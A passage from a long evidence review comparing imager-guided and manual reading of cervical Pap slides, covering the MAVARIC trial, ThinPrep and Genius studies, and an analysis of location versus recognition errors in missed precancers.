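The imager-read slides led to the detection of 71 more cases of CIN2+, or 1.3 per 1,000 women, and to 170 more biopsies. Biopsies found CIN2+ about as often in women flagged only by the imager-read slide (35%) as in those flagged only by the smear (30%).

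When one slide was normal and the other abnormal, the report to the doctor named the test that had found the abnormality. Doctors who trusted one test more could have biopsied more of the women it flagged, but the biopsy rates were almost the same, at 69% and 71%. A pathologist who didn't know the cytology results reread about three-quarters of the biopsies, which were all the team could obtain. By that pathologist's diagnoses, reading slides with the imager had found 85 more cases than the other test.

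The study is strong evidence that the new package detected more precancer than the old one. The imager-read slides yielded more cases even though they were made from leftover cells. But the package combined a liquid-based slide with an imager, and the laboratory didn't also read the ThinPrep slides manually for the comparison. The extra 71 cases could have come from clearer slides, from guided reading, or from clearer slides that more than made up for cases missed because of guided reading.

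### MAVARIC

Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) removed that ambiguity in *MAVARIC* (Manual Assessment Versus Automated Reading In Cytology) by having the same liquid-based slides read both ways. Between March 2006 and February 2009, the trial collected samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester, almost all aged 25 to 64, and analysed 72,837. It randomly assigned 24,566 to manual reading only and 48,271 to both manual and guided reading. It also randomly assigned samples between the two commercial systems, ThinPrep and SurePath, each with its own imager.

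For women in the paired group, the worse of the two results determined their follow-up. A high-grade result led straight to colposcopy. After a low-grade result, the laboratory tested the sample for HPV, and women who tested positive went to colposcopy. A precancer found by either method therefore had a good chance of reaching a biopsy.

The final result of guided reading included a rapid review, a quick second look over the whole slide that English laboratories used as a quality check. Some cases credited to guided reading may therefore have been found by someone looking beyond the selected fields, and without the review it might have found fewer.

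Doctors found CIN2+ in 707 women in the paired group.

| | Manual reading found it | Manual reading missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided reading found it | 577 | 31 | 608 |
| Guided reading missed it | 83 | 16 | 99 |
| Total | 660 | 47 | 707 |

The trial's main measure was relative sensitivity, the number of cases found by guided reading divided by the number found by manual reading. Guided reading found 608 cases and manual reading found 660, a ratio of 0.92, so guided reading detected 8% fewer cases. Precancers missed by both methods don't enter the calculation. This is useful because women with two negative readings seldom have a biopsy, so nobody knows how many had CIN2+.

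The uncertainty depends mainly on the 114 women whose disease only one reading found. For paired data, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is

√((83 + 31) / (660 × 608)) = 0.017,

which gives a 95% interval of 0.89 to 0.95. The results chapter of the trial report prints the same interval. The executive summary gives the lower limit as 0.85, which doesn't fit the counts and looks like a misprint. If the two methods were equally good, a split as uneven as 83 to 31 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 trials.

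Guided reading missed 52 more cases than manual reading among 48,271 women, or 1.1 per 1,000. For CIN3 or worse, which is more likely to progress to cancer, Kitchener and colleagues report a loss of 5%.

Each reading also found cases that the other missed. Manual reading alone found 660 of the 707 cases (93.4%) and guided reading alone found 608 (86.0%). Together they found 691 (97.7%), which is 31 more than manual reading alone and 83 more than guided reading alone. These percentages overestimate true sensitivity because they leave out precancer that nobody found.

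At least 16 women had disease that both manual and guided reading missed. Guided reading missed 12.6% of the women whose disease manual reading had found. If it had missed the same share of the women whom manual reading had overlooked, the two methods would have had only four or five misses in common. The methods therefore tended to fail on the same slides, as one would expect if some samples contained few or no abnormal cells. A second reading of such a slide, by either method, will often fail as well.

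The paired design was essential to detecting such a small difference. In the group with manual reading only, doctors found CIN2+ in 398 of 24,566 women (1.62%). In the paired group they found it in 1.46%, although reading each slide twice should, if anything, have led to more diagnoses. That gap could easily be chance (p = 0.10), but at 1.6 per 1,000 women it is larger than the difference between guided and manual reading that the trial was designed to measure. If one group had received only manual reading and the other only guided reading, variation between the groups could have hidden or exaggerated the effect.

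Guided reading was slightly more specific than manual reading (ratio 1.006), or roughly six fewer false positives per 1,000 women without CIN2+. Manual reading produced about five extra false positives for every extra case of CIN2+ it found. Kitchener and colleagues judged the gain in specificity too small to matter clinically and concluded that there weren't enough grounds to recommend automation.

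### Objections to the trial

MAVARIC's readers all worked in one laboratory, so the result might not apply elsewhere if they were unusually good at manual reading or never became comfortable with the imagers. Kitchener and colleagues point out that the laboratory graded 3.6% of samples as borderline, 2.4% as mildly abnormal and 1.2% as moderately or severely abnormal, much like England as a whole. This is good evidence that the women and the manual grading were not unusual, but weaker evidence about guided reading, since other English laboratories had no comparable figures for it. The range between sites in the American ThinPrep trial also suggests that laboratories can differ a good deal in how much they gain from an imager.

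Manual reading may also have come out ahead only because it called more slides slightly abnormal. Most of the additional findings were low-grade. Manual reading alone detected 192 additional low-grade abnormalities in HPV-positive women, and 47 additional high-grade ones. Whatever the method, a reader who flags more doubtful slides will find more precancer and raise more false alarms. If a programme asked women with low-grade results to return for another test instead of sending them to colposcopy, many of the extra cases of CIN2+ would have been found later or not at all, and manual reading would have had a smaller advantage.

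Kitchener and colleagues accept that the low-grade results explain much of the difference, but argue that these findings were worth having. They estimated that the extra referrals would lead to a CIN2+ diagnosis about as often as the referrals the English programme already accepted for women with mild abnormalities and a positive HPV test. On that view, manual readers were doing more than raising extra alarms, since the HPV test had removed many of the false ones before colposcopy. A difference in caution over borderline cells also does not easily explain the 47 high-grade abnormalities.

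Even if the missed abnormalities were low-grade, missing them matters because a guided reader who passes a mildly abnormal cell as normal doesn't go on to a full manual review, and the rest of the slide may hold something worse. The researchers reviewed the missed cases and found that the imager had presented abnormal cells in most of them.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Guided reading compared with | Standard | Result for guided reading |
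|---|---|---|---|
| ThinPrep approval trial | Manual reading of the same slide | Panel of cytopathologists | HSIL+ sensitivity 79.9%, against 74.1% |
| FocalPoint GS trial | Manual reading of SurePath slides | Cytology | HSIL+ sensitivity 85.3%, against 65.7% |
| Davey and colleagues | Manual reading of a conventional smear from the same sample | Tissue | 1.3 more cases of CIN2+ per 1,000 women |
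| MAVARIC | Manual reading of the same slide | Tissue | 1.1 fewer cases of CIN2+ per 1,000 women |

The Australian and English results could both be right if liquid-based slides are so much easier to read than conventional smears that guided reading of them finds more disease than the old test but less than a full manual review. Davey and colleagues estimated that the imager would raise Australia's detection rate from 7.7 to 9.0 cases per 1,000 women, an increase of 17%. If guided reading finds only 92% of what manual reading finds on the same slides, manual reading of liquid-based slides would have to find about 27% more CIN2+ than reading conventional smears does. But Davey and colleagues reviewed the earlier research and considered it insufficient to show that liquid-based slides were more accurate at all. The change of slide probably explains some of the disagreement, and the rest may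 come from differences between the laboratories.

The American trials are harder to reconcile with MAVARIC, because they also compared guided reading with manual reading of liquid-based slides. The results differ partly because the trials used different standards. In the ThinPrep trial, nearly all of the significant gain was in ASC-US, and most women with ASC-US turn out not to have CIN2+. A method could therefore find many more ASC-US slides without finding more precancer, and a standard based on tissue would count those slides only if they led to a case of CIN2+.

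The two trials also had opposite results for mild abnormalities. American cytotechnologists called 45 ASC-US slides negative with the imager, compared with 83 in manual reading. In Manchester, guided readers missed mild abnormalities that manual readers had caught. Both trials used the same kind of machine, which suggests that detecting these abnormalities depends a lot on how readers respond to the fields. Training, local habits and a laboratory's tolerance for false alarms could all affect that response.

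Manual reading in England may also have been harder to improve on, because it consisted of a full reading followed by a rapid review. In the FocalPoint GS trial, manual readers detected only about two-thirds of high-grade slides, and the gain from the imager was large. A laboratory with weak manual screening could benefit from an imager even if one with strong manual screening would do worse with it.

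The trials also differed in their financial backing. The makers of the imagers needed the American trials to win approval, while a public body, Britain's National Institute for Health Research, paid for MAVARIC. Funding can influence which comparison a trial makes and which results its authors emphasise. But it doesn't explain the whole pattern, because Australia's public medical research council helped to fund the study by Davey and colleagues, whose results favoured the imager.

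MAVARIC deserves the most weight on whether guided reading finds as much precancer as manual reading of the same slide. It had a paired design, with 707 cases and tissue as the reference standard, and no manufacturer paid for it. The best single estimate is that guided reading finds about 8% less precancer, but it is quite uncertain how well that figure applies to laboratories with other routines.

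### How much time guided reading saved

The trials agree much more closely on speed. In the ThinPrep approval trial, all eight cytotechnologists worked faster with the imager, and Cytyc set the original limit at 200 slides a day, twice the limit for manual reading. In MAVARIC, guided readers read 60–80% more slides per day, or 38–44% less time per slide. An earlier study by Bolger, Heffron and colleagues (2006), which Murphy and colleagues cite, found a 42% reduction.

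Davey and colleagues report a larger saving in a separate timing study of the same Sydney cytologists. The cytologists took an average of 4.7 minutes to evaluate and report an imager-read slide and 10.6 minutes for a conventional smear, a reduction of 56%. The clearer slides may again explain some of the reduction.

These time savings are all well below the 82% reduction in fields viewed, from 120 to 22. Handling the slide, checking the sample and recording the result take time with either method, and some slides need a full review in addition to the selected fields.

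In MAVARIC, each case of CIN2+ cost slightly more to detect with guided reading (£2,892) than with manual reading (£2,838), including the equipment and the women's later care. Guided reading saved staff time, but the machines cost money and the total was divided among fewer cases.

### Digital galleries against the imager

More recent comparisons test a newer product against the ThinPrep imager as the established method. In Murphy and colleagues (2025), two pairs of readers, each made up of a cytotechnologist and a pathologist, assessed 1,500 consecutive cases from the Dallas laboratory with both the imager and Hologic's Genius system. One pair used the imager first and the other used Genius first, with a two-week gap before switching. This avoids the fixed order of the ThinPrep approval trial.

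| Agreement with the laboratory's original diagnosis | ThinPrep imager | Genius |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 94.8% | 91.5% |
| Negative cases | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| ASC-US+ cases | 66 of 87 (75.9%) | 74 of 87 (85.1%) |

Readers found eight more of the 87 abnormal cases with Genius than with the imager, but they also called more of the negative cases abnormal. They reported ASC-US+ in 10.0% of cases with Genius, compared with 6.3% with the imager, and sent 247 cases to a pathologist instead of 153. Even with the extra referrals, reading all the cases took about half as long with Genius.

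The choice of standard favours the imager. The original diagnoses came from the laboratory's routine work, in which cytotechnologists used the ThinPrep imager. If the imager had led them to miss an abnormality, a reader who later found it with Genius would be counted as wrong. Some apparent false positives could therefore be real findings, and nobody can tell how many without biopsy results. Murphy and colleagues suggest inexperience with Genius as another explanation, since their readers already knew the imager well.

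The researchers found no significant difference for abnormal cases (p = 0.126), but they used a test meant for two separate groups of slides, and both readings were of the same 87 slides. A test for paired readings could favour Genius more clearly or be similarly uncertain, depending on how often each system found cases that the other missed. The study included only four HSIL cases, too few for any test to be informative about the abnormalities that matter most.

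An earlier validation slightly favoured Genius. Cantley, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of AI-assisted ThinPrep® Pap test screening*, found agreement with the reference diagnosis in 62.1% of digital reviews and 55.8% of reviews by microscope. The disagreements can't all be counted as missed disease, because the team made new slides from leftover fluid, so the cells on them were not the ones behind the original diagnosis, and more than half of the abnormal cases were equivocal ones on which specialists often disagree. For high-grade disease, Murphy and colleagues cite a larger retrospective comparison by Ikenberg, Lieder and colleagues (2023), which found that Genius was more sensitive than the ThinPrep imager for ASC-H, HSIL and worse.

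The Dallas laboratory adopted Genius for routine work on 1 August 2024. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared 512,177 cases from before and after the change. The average number of cases per cytologist per day rose from 74.5 to 94.7. The share of ASC-US+ results rose from 4.9% to 6.4%, mostly because there were more ASC-US results. Results of ASC-H or worse rose from 5.1 to 5.7 per 1,000 cases. One of the paper's five authors works for Hologic.

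Weatherhead and colleagues interpret the shift as better detection. With so many cases, it is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the experiment with 1,500 cases had a result in the same direction. But the two periods involved different women and partly different cytologists, and the laboratory did not read the same slides with both systems. The paper also doesn't check the additional abnormal results against biopsies. The rise in ASC-H and worse is more promising, because those grades reflect precancer much more often than ASC-US does, but it amounts to fewer than one extra result per 1,000 cases.

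## Whether missed cells were hidden or shown and not recognised

In MAVARIC, guided reading missed 83 cases of CIN2+ that manual reading found. Such a miss can be a location error, in which the machine showed the reader none of the abnormal cells, or a recognition error, which MAVARIC calls an interpretation error, in which it showed at least some of them but the reader passed them as normal. Better ranking software can bring hidden cells into view, but it can't make a reader recognise cells that are already there.

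### Two steps to a catch

Guided reading catches an abnormal slide only if the imager shows some of the abnormal cells and the reader recognises them. The probability of catching the slide is L × R, where L is the probability that the imager shows abnormal cells and R is the probability that the reader recognises them once shown. If the imager shows abnormal cells on 95% of abnormal slides and the reader recognises them on 80% of those, guided reading catches 76% of abnormal slides.

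R depends on how many fields contain abnormal cells. Suppose there are k such fields and the reader has the same chance, r, of recognising the abnormality in each. One recognition is enough to trigger a full manual review, so the reader misses the slide only by passing all k fields. If each field is an independent chance,

R = 1 − (1 − r)^k.

| Fields with abnormal cells (k) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
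|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 84% |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 94% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 99% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |

These values of r are illustrative, and assuming independence tends to overstate how many slides the reader catches, because the cells in different fields often come from the same lesion and the same person judges them all. Suppose the reader recognises cells from half of all lesions 60% of the time and never recognises cells from the other half. The average for a single field is still 30%, but with five fields the reader catches just under half of the slides, instead of the 83% expected under independence.

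The imager also affects R, because its ranking determines k. On a slide with abnormal cells in many places, one imager might show five of those places and another only one. Neither has made a location error, but at r = 0.3 the reader would catch the slide 83% of the time with the first imager and 30% with the second. If the reader using the second imager misses the slide, a reviewer who later finds the one abnormal field shown will record a recognition error, although better ranking would probably have prevented the miss.

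The formula applies only to slides that have abnormal cells on them. If the brush missed the lesion, or the processor left the lesion's cells in the vial, neither the imager nor the reader can find the lesion.

### What rereading the missed slides found

Researchers tell the two errors apart by re-examining slides that readers called negative during guided reading, from women who turned out to have disease. They check the original fields first, then the rest of the slide.

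Kitchener and colleagues could review 61 slides from women whose CIN2+ had been missed in guided reading. The selected fields contained abnormal cells on 46 slides and none on the other 15. Six of those 15 were missed because of FocalPoint's slide score, which had classed them as No Further Review, so no cytotechnologist had looked at their fields. The other nine were location errors, which made up 16% of the 55 misses on slides that someone had read.

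The proportion was almost the same in an Australian study, *Comparison of the sensitivity of conventional cytology and the ThinPrep Imaging System* (Halford, Batty and colleagues, 2010). Of 37 misses, 31 had abnormal cells in the fields, mostly in only a few of them. The formula predicts this, since readers are most likely to pass a slide when few of its fields contain abnormal cells.

Two American groups started from later diagnoses. Barroeta, Reilly and colleagues (*Utility of the Thin Prep Imaging System® in the detection of squamous*, 2012) took the 180 HSIL results a laboratory reported in 2007 and found 45 women with a negative, imager-read Pap test in the year before. Two screeners reviewed the original 22 fields on each earlier slide and then examined the whole slide. Goyal, Heymann and colleagues (*Underrecognized Patterns of High-Grade Squamous Intraepithelial Lesion on ThinPrep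 Preparations*, 2021) studied 57 women with a positive HPV test and a negative Pap test who had a high-grade lesion on biopsy within six months.

| Study | Missed slides | Abnormal cells in the fields | Abnormal cells not in the fields | Negative or unsatisfactory on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchener and colleagues (MAVARIC) | 61 | 46 | 15, including 6 No Further Review | — |
| Halford and colleagues | 37 | 31 | 6 | — |
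| Barroeta and colleagues | 45 | 9 | 4 | 31 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 57 | 36 | 4 | 17 |

The figures from Barroeta and colleagues account for 44 of the 45 slides. Goyal and colleagues call their 36 "screening or interpretative errors" and distinguish them from the four slides with rare abnormal cells that the imager had not flagged.

Location errors made up 23 of 145 misses (16%), excluding the No Further Review slides and those on which reviewers found nothing abnormal. The proportion ranged from 10% in Goyal et al. to 31% in Barroeta et al., but the 31% is based on only 13 slides. The studies used different definitions, so the pooled figure is rough. Still, recognition errors outnumbered location errors by at least two to one in all four studies.

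### How much of the shortfall comes from the imager

A count of misses doesn't give L or R, because it leaves out the slides that guided reading caught. MAVARIC allows a rough estimate. Manual reading found 660 cases of CIN2+, so those slides presumably had recognisable abnormal cells. Guided reading found 577 of these cases and missed 83. If the 61 reviewed slides are typical of those 83, about 20 of the misses were location errors and about 63 were recognition errors.

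The machines would then have shown abnormal cells on about 640 of the 660 slides, which makes L about 97%. Readers recognised them on 577 of those 640, so R was about 90%. Multiplying L by R gives the 87% that guided reading found. Perfect ranking would have recovered about 20 cases, and perfect recognition about 63. The true L may be somewhat lower than 97%, because the rapid review that followed guided reading could have caught some slides whose fields contained no abnormal cells.

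Manual readers make recognition errors too, so the 63 in guided reading overstate the difference between the two methods. Guided reading found 31 cases that manual reading missed, and all 31 must have been recognition errors, because the manual reader had the entire slide to look at. Guided readers therefore made roughly 32 more recognition errors than manual readers. The imagers added about 20 location errors, which can't occur in full manual review. Together these make up the shortfall of 52 cases, with location errors accounting for about two-fifths of it, though they were only a quarter of the misses.

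Because only 61 slides were reviewed, the number of location errors among the 83 could plausibly be from 13 to 30, which would account for between a quarter and almost three-fifths of the shortfall. There is good evidence that most missed cells were in view, but much weaker evidence that the reader, rather than the machine, explains why guided reading did worse.

A study of anal slides shows how much the balance between hidden and unrecognised cells depends on the reader. Anal cells look much like cervical cells. In *Is there a role for the ThinPrep Imaging System in reporting anal cytology?*, Roberts, Jin and colleagues ran 419 slides from gay men in Sydney through the ThinPrep imager. Cytologists who did not know the original reports looked at the 22 fields it selected and decided whether each slide needed a full review. Manual reading had found an abnormality on 89 slides from men who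 also had a high-grade lesion on biopsy. The cytologists sent 82 of these for full review and passed seven as negative.

The researchers re-examined all seven slides. On two, a few ASC-US cells were in a single selected field. On two more, the ASC-US and LSIL cells were in fields the imager hadn't selected. On another, a single small cell with a dark, partly degenerated nucleus was also outside the selected fields. On the last two, the rescreeners found nothing abnormal and disagreed with the original report.

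That makes three location errors and two recognition errors, whereas recognition errors usually outnumber location errors. But if abnormal cells prompted all 82 referrals, the imager had shown them on 84 of 87 slides, or 97%, the same as the estimate for MAVARIC. The difference was in the readers, who recognised them on 82 of those 84 slides. About half the slides in the study were abnormal, which may have kept readers alert. When readers recognise nearly all the abnormal cells they are shown, most misses will be location errors, even if the imager is no worse.

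Guided reading also missed milder abnormalities more often. It missed none of the 45 slides that manual readers had graded HSIL, two of the 22 graded ASC-H and five of the 23 graded ASC-US or LSIL. (These add up to 90, but the published total is 89.) The milder findings are worth catching because all these men had a high-grade lesion.

### What a reviewer knows

Reviewers who decide whether an abnormality was visible in the original fields usually know or suspect that the woman had disease. The first reader saw the slide among hundreds, nearly all normal. A reviewer who expects a lesion will search longer and give more weight to a doubtful nucleus, so some "recognition errors" may involve cells that few readers would have marked in routine work.

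Every woman in Barroeta and colleagues' study had later received an HSIL result, so a screener who knew how the researchers had chosen the slides would have expected some to be abnormal, even though the paper calls the screeners "blinded". Goyal and colleagues added 57 slides from women with negative HPV tests and negative follow-up, and four people read all 114 independently. This was a better safeguard, but it did not cover the final step, when the four worked together with the imager and reviewed only the slides from women with disease.

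The way reviewers classify slides also biases the count towards recognition errors. They count a slide as "shown" if a single atypical cell appears in one field, even if a large group of HSIL cells lies outside the fields. Halford and colleagues found that most misses had abnormal cells in only a few fields, which suggests that some of these slides were borderline cases of this kind.

Goyal and colleagues give the best indication of what readers failed to recognise. Three patterns stood out. The first was atypical metaplastic cells, from the zone where squamous cells replace glandular ones. Even healthy metaplastic cells are small and have relatively large nuclei when immature, so they and HSIL are easily mistaken for each other. The second was atypical repair, which looks like the healing that follows inflammation. The third was rare syncytial groups, which are clumps of cells with indistinct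 borders. A reader could see any of these and decide that it was harmless. "Recognition error" therefore covers both failing to notice a cell and noticing it but misjudging it, and looking more carefully is likely to reduce only the first.

Manual readers make the same mistakes. In their review *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (2022), Macios and Nowakowski cite a pooled analysis in which reviewers reclassified 340 of 655 negative slides (52%) as abnormal. In other studies they cite, the share was as low as 5–15%. This wide range suggests that the result depends heavily on who rereads the slides and what they know.

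Missed slides also often have few abnormal cells. In one study that the review cites, 34 of 43 missed smears (79%) had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of 45 smears (11%) that readers had correctly called abnormal. If a hundred abnormal cells were scattered over a slide, even 22 randomly chosen fields would almost certainly include some of them, so scarcity on that scale is mainly a problem for the reader. It becomes a problem for the imager when there are only a few abnormal cells, or when they all lie in one clump.

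### The slides with nothing to find

The screeners still found nothing abnormal on 31 of Barroeta and colleagues' 45 slides after examining every part of them. Goyal and colleagues judged 17 of 57 slides (30%) negative or unsatisfactory. Some of these women may have developed a lesion after the test, but most high-grade lesions found within six months or a year were probably already there. More likely, the lesion's cells never reached the slide, or they were so hard to interpret that the reviewers also judged them normal.

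These slides show that the imager can do little about some missed disease. They also make it hard to accept at face value the main figures Barroeta and colleagues report for the imager, a sensitivity of 99.95% for any abnormality and a false-negative rate of 0.05%. Four slides with abnormal cells outside the fields would give that false-negative rate if the laboratory reported about 8,000 abnormal results in the year, which is plausible for 111,080 Pap tests.

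But the study could count a miss only if the woman had another Pap test within about a year and that test showed HSIL. It left out women who did not return in that time, whose next result was milder, or whose next test was also falsely negative. The four misses therefore come from a small group of women under close observation, while the 8,000 abnormal results would come from all the women screened. Of the women with HSIL in 2007, a quarter (45 of 180) had received a negative result from an imager-read slide within the previous year. That proportion is more useful to a patient, even though the screeners could identify no error by the imager or the reader on most of those slides.

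### Rereading slides with no known disease

Hindsight matters less if researchers reread ordinary negative slides before anyone knows which women have disease. Martin, Michael and colleagues (2014), in *Does total manual rescreening of negative pap tests screened by the thinprep*, studied 3,340 slides that cytotechnologists had called negative after viewing the 22 fields. The same cytotechnologist then screened the whole slide. This second look led to an abnormal diagnosis on 181 slides (5.4%), none of them HSIL: 147 ASC-US, 6 ASC-H, 9 atypical glandular cells and 19 LSIL.

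The same person had just called the fields normal, so most of the new findings probably came from elsewhere on the slide, although some may have been changes of mind. The unseen part of a slide therefore quite often contains something a reader would report, but much of what was found here was of little consequence. Only 43 of the 147 women with an HPV result tested positive, and biopsies found one case of CIN2.

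Martin and colleagues concluded that the imager is "highly accurate in excluding HSIL", but their study was too small to establish that. With no HSIL on 3,340 slides, the true rate could be as high as 0.9 per 1,000, which is close to MAVARIC's entire shortfall of 1.1 cases of CIN2+ per 1,000 women. The estimated 20 location errors in MAVARIC come to about 0.4 per 1,000 women. At that rate, one or two cases of CIN2+ would be expected among Martin and colleagues' slides, and they found one. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible, although their conclusions about the imager are opposite.

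A similar exercise at a Pittsburgh hospital found far fewer abnormal slides. When the laboratory introduced the ThinPrep imager in December 2004, 17 cytotechnologists each manually rescreened 200 slides that they had called negative with it. *Introduction of the Thin Prep Imaging System™ (TIS)* (Chivukula, Saad and colleagues, 2007) reports that only four of the 3,400 slides were abnormal, all LSIL. That is 0.12%, which the paper misprints as 0.012%.

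The rate was about 46 times as high in the study by Martin and colleagues as in the Pittsburgh study. Most of the gap is in ASC-US, the least reproducible grade, for which the Pittsburgh group reported no missed cases. The gap is smaller for LSIL, at 19 slides compared with 4. The Pittsburgh rescreening was also partly meant to familiarise staff with the imager's slides, and the cytotechnologists may have dismissed doubtful cells that Martin and colleagues would have sent to a pathologist. The number of abnormalities hidden outside the fields therefore depends a good deal on how mild a change the laboratory counts.

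### How a narrow view makes cells harder to recognise

Even when a field contains abnormal cells, they can be harder to recognise in that isolated field than in a full review of the slide. Some recognition errors may therefore result from the way the machine presents the slide.

Apart from the object at the centre, abnormal cells can be anywhere in a field, including at the edge, where part of a group may be out of view. Of 39 errors that reviewers examined in one series, seven involved cells at the edge of a field. If the cells had been scattered evenly, about seven would have fallen within the outer tenth of the radius, which holds 19% of a circle's area, so this count doesn't prove that the edge is especially risky. A cytotechnologist who sees part of a suspicious group has to decide to move the stage to see the rest.

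In a full review the cytotechnologist doesn't have to make that decision, because neighbouring fields overlap. A cell at the edge of one field appears closer to the centre of the next. The 120 fields of a full ThinPrep review have a combined area about 1.45 times that of the cell spot, so a cell appears up to 1.45 times on average. A cell in the 22 selected fields, which mostly don't overlap, usually appears once.

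If a reader's chance of recognising a particular cell at each look (r) is 30%, and 45% of cells get a second look, the formula gives an average recognition rate of about 39%. This again assumes that the looks are independent, and a second look seconds after the first may add less. On the other hand, the manual reader has to concentrate for 120 fields instead of 22, so r could be lower in a full review.

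Isolated fields also remove context, because cytotechnologists judge a doubtful cell partly by comparing it with others on the slide. One slightly dark nucleus could be an artefact, but several similar ones in different places are more suspicious. If the imager shows only one of them, the reader can't make that comparison. Overlapping nuclei in crowded groups are hard to assess individually, so it helps to know whether other groups on the slide look the same. On a slide with few cells, any one field may contain little for comparison.

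Missing context can cause false alarms as well as misses. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging System* (2020), Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues had one inexperienced doctor read 1,500 slides in full and then only the 22 machine-selected fields on each. In two cases, the doctor diagnosed ASC-US from the fields but found *Candida*, a yeast, in the manual reading. Yeast infections can cause harmless changes in nearby nuclei, so seeing the yeast would have helped explain the odd-looking cells.

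False positives rose from 6 to 19 among 1,440 slides that the reference diagnosis classed as negative, and Özcan and colleagues suggest that the restricted view was one reason. In routine use, however, an ASC-US finding in the fields would have triggered a full review, giving the reader a second chance to find the yeast. If missing context leads a reader to pass an abnormal cell as normal, no full review follows to correct the mistake.

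The study also contains evidence that a narrower view can help. The doctor detected 45 of 56 abnormal slides from the fields, compared with 35 in the full reading, where all the abnormal cells were available. The full reading came first, so practice could explain some of the improvement. But for an inexperienced reader, being taken to the suspicious places may well have helped more than losing the context hurt.

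### Glandular abnormalities

Most trials of guided reading focused on squamous abnormalities, which are much more common than glandular ones. Adenocarcinoma, cancer of the glandular cells, is harder to detect because it often begins inside the cervical canal, where a brush may not reach it, and because glandular cells tend to lie in groups. Macios and Nowakowski cite a Swedish audit in which women with normal screening results had an 89% lower risk of squamous cancer but only a 60% lower risk of adenocarcinoma.

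The ThinPrep imager partly allows for this by reserving two fields for clusters. Roberts and colleagues explain that these fields are meant to represent glandular groups.

Friedlander, Rudomina and Lin (2008), in *Effectiveness of the Thin Prep® Imaging System in the detection of adenocarcinoma*, reviewed 124 slides from women with confirmed adenocarcinoma of the reproductive organs. Only 70 of the slides had atypical glandular cells, and the imager's fields included such cells on 68 of those (97%). Laboratories had originally reported nine of the 70 as benign. Eight of those nine had atypical cells in the imager's fields, and six came from cancers of the lining of the womb, which a Pap test can detect only if the tumour sheds cells that reach the cervix.

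Akca and Erkilic (2022) reported similar numbers in *Diagnostic utility of ThinPrep Imaging System® for detecting atypical glandular cells*. Of 126 slides from women with confirmed glandular cancer or its precursor, 70 had atypical glandular cells. Two experienced pathologists found these cells on 66 slides with the imager but on only 48 in manual reading. On the four slides they missed with the imager, the atypical cells were not in the 22 fields it selected.

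Location errors thus affected between 3% and 6% of the slides with abnormal glandular cells in these two studies. More surprisingly, at least 18 slides had cells that the pathologists recognised in the selected fields but not when they searched the whole slide manually. For rare groups of glandular cells, the imager seems to have improved recognition considerably. However, all the slides came from women with disease, which gave the pathologists good reason to suspect whatever the machine showed them. A cytotechnologist screening mostly normal slides might benefit less.

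Jayamohan, Karabakhtsian and colleagues (2009), in *Accuracy Of Thinprep Imaging System In Detecting Atypical Glandular Cells*, used a stricter test by checking whether the fields contained the most diagnostically important cells. They did on 32 of 39 slides (82%). On the other seven, one of them an adenocarcinoma, the most abnormal cells were outside the fields. The laboratory had still reported all 39 cases as atypical glandular cells or adenocarcinoma, either because milder changes in the fields led to a full review or because a quality check caught the abnormality. Because the study included only reported cases, it left out any glandular abnormality that both guided reading and the quality checks had missed.

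The difference between 82% and 94–97% shows why the trigger for a full review matters. The fields don't have to include the most abnormal cells on the slide, as long as they include something that makes the reader look further. Jayamohan and colleagues recommended a full review for potentially atypical or reactive groups, and for groups of cells from the womb lining in women aged 40 or over. This lowers the threshold for a full review where the fields are least likely to show the most abnormal cells.

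Together, the two studies of confirmed cancers found no atypical glandular cells on 110 of 250 slides (44%), so even a perfect imager would have had none to show the reader on those slides. Location errors accounted for six slides.

### Too few cells, infections and benign changes

A Pap report also records whether the sample was adequate and whether there were signs of infection or other benign changes. According to Hologic (2023), the ThinPrep Integrated Imager is meant to help with all the criteria in the Bethesda System, not only cancer and precancer. For these other findings, the 22 fields are supposed to represent the whole slide, although the software picked them for their unusual cells.

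In the ThinPrep approval trial, guided readers rejected 29 slides as unsatisfactory, while manual readers rejected 66. The panel agreed with about a quarter of the rejections under either method. Because guided readers rejected fewer slides, they let more poor samples through, recognising 8 of the 58 unsatisfactory slides instead of 17, but they also wrongly rejected fewer adequate ones, 21 instead of 49.

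The selection of fields could explain some of this. Suppose half of a cell spot is bare and the other half has 80 cells per field. The whole slide averages 40 cells per field, or about 3,300 cells, which is below the minimum of 5,000. If the imager selects all 22 fields from the populated half, they average 80 cells, which gives an estimate of 6,600. A cytotechnologist who counts only in those fields could therefore report a sample with too few cells as negative. Counting ten fields across the diameter of the spot would usually include the bare part.

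Cytyc's follow-up study of the disputed slides compared the trial's method of judging adequacy with a control cell count. It also tested an estimate from the whole slide under the 1991 Bethesda criteria, a count in ten fields across the diameter, and a count in the imager's 22 fields. The methods based on the 1991 criteria, including the trial's, did not agree with one another or with the control count. The "true" total of 58 unsatisfactory slides was also based on those criteria, so the fall from 17 to 8 is a less certain measure of harm than it appears.

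The reader can compare either count with the minimum, but a count in the 22 fields may still be biased by where those fields lie. When cells are unevenly spread, counting across the diameter is safer.

Roberts and colleagues found another way adequacy checks can fail. Manual readers had judged 47 of the anal slides unsatisfactory, and guided readers passed 13 (28%) of these as negative. Anal samples contain many squamous cells without nuclei, which don't count towards the minimum. The researchers thought cytologists trained on cervical slides had probably counted them anyway. They considered this level of false reassurance unacceptable for a screening programme, because those men should have had another test.

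Reports of benign changes, a category that included infections and inflammation, also fell in the ThinPrep approval trial, from 405 of 9,550 women (4.2%) with manual reading to 293 (3.1%) with guided reading. Readers could easily miss a yeast or parasite outside the chosen fields, since the software ranks nuclei, not organisms. But the expert panel did not check these diagnoses, so some of the 112 additional reports from manual reading may have been wrong. Readers may also have recorded fewer harmless findings when working faster.

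## How attention changes when a machine has searched first

In a full manual review, a cytotechnologist spends most of the time searching for the few cells that look abnormal, then decides what they are. An imager does most of that searching. The cytotechnologist still has to do some searching within each field, because even a barely adequate ThinPrep slide averages about 60 cells per field, but now mainly judges what is in the fields the machine has chosen.

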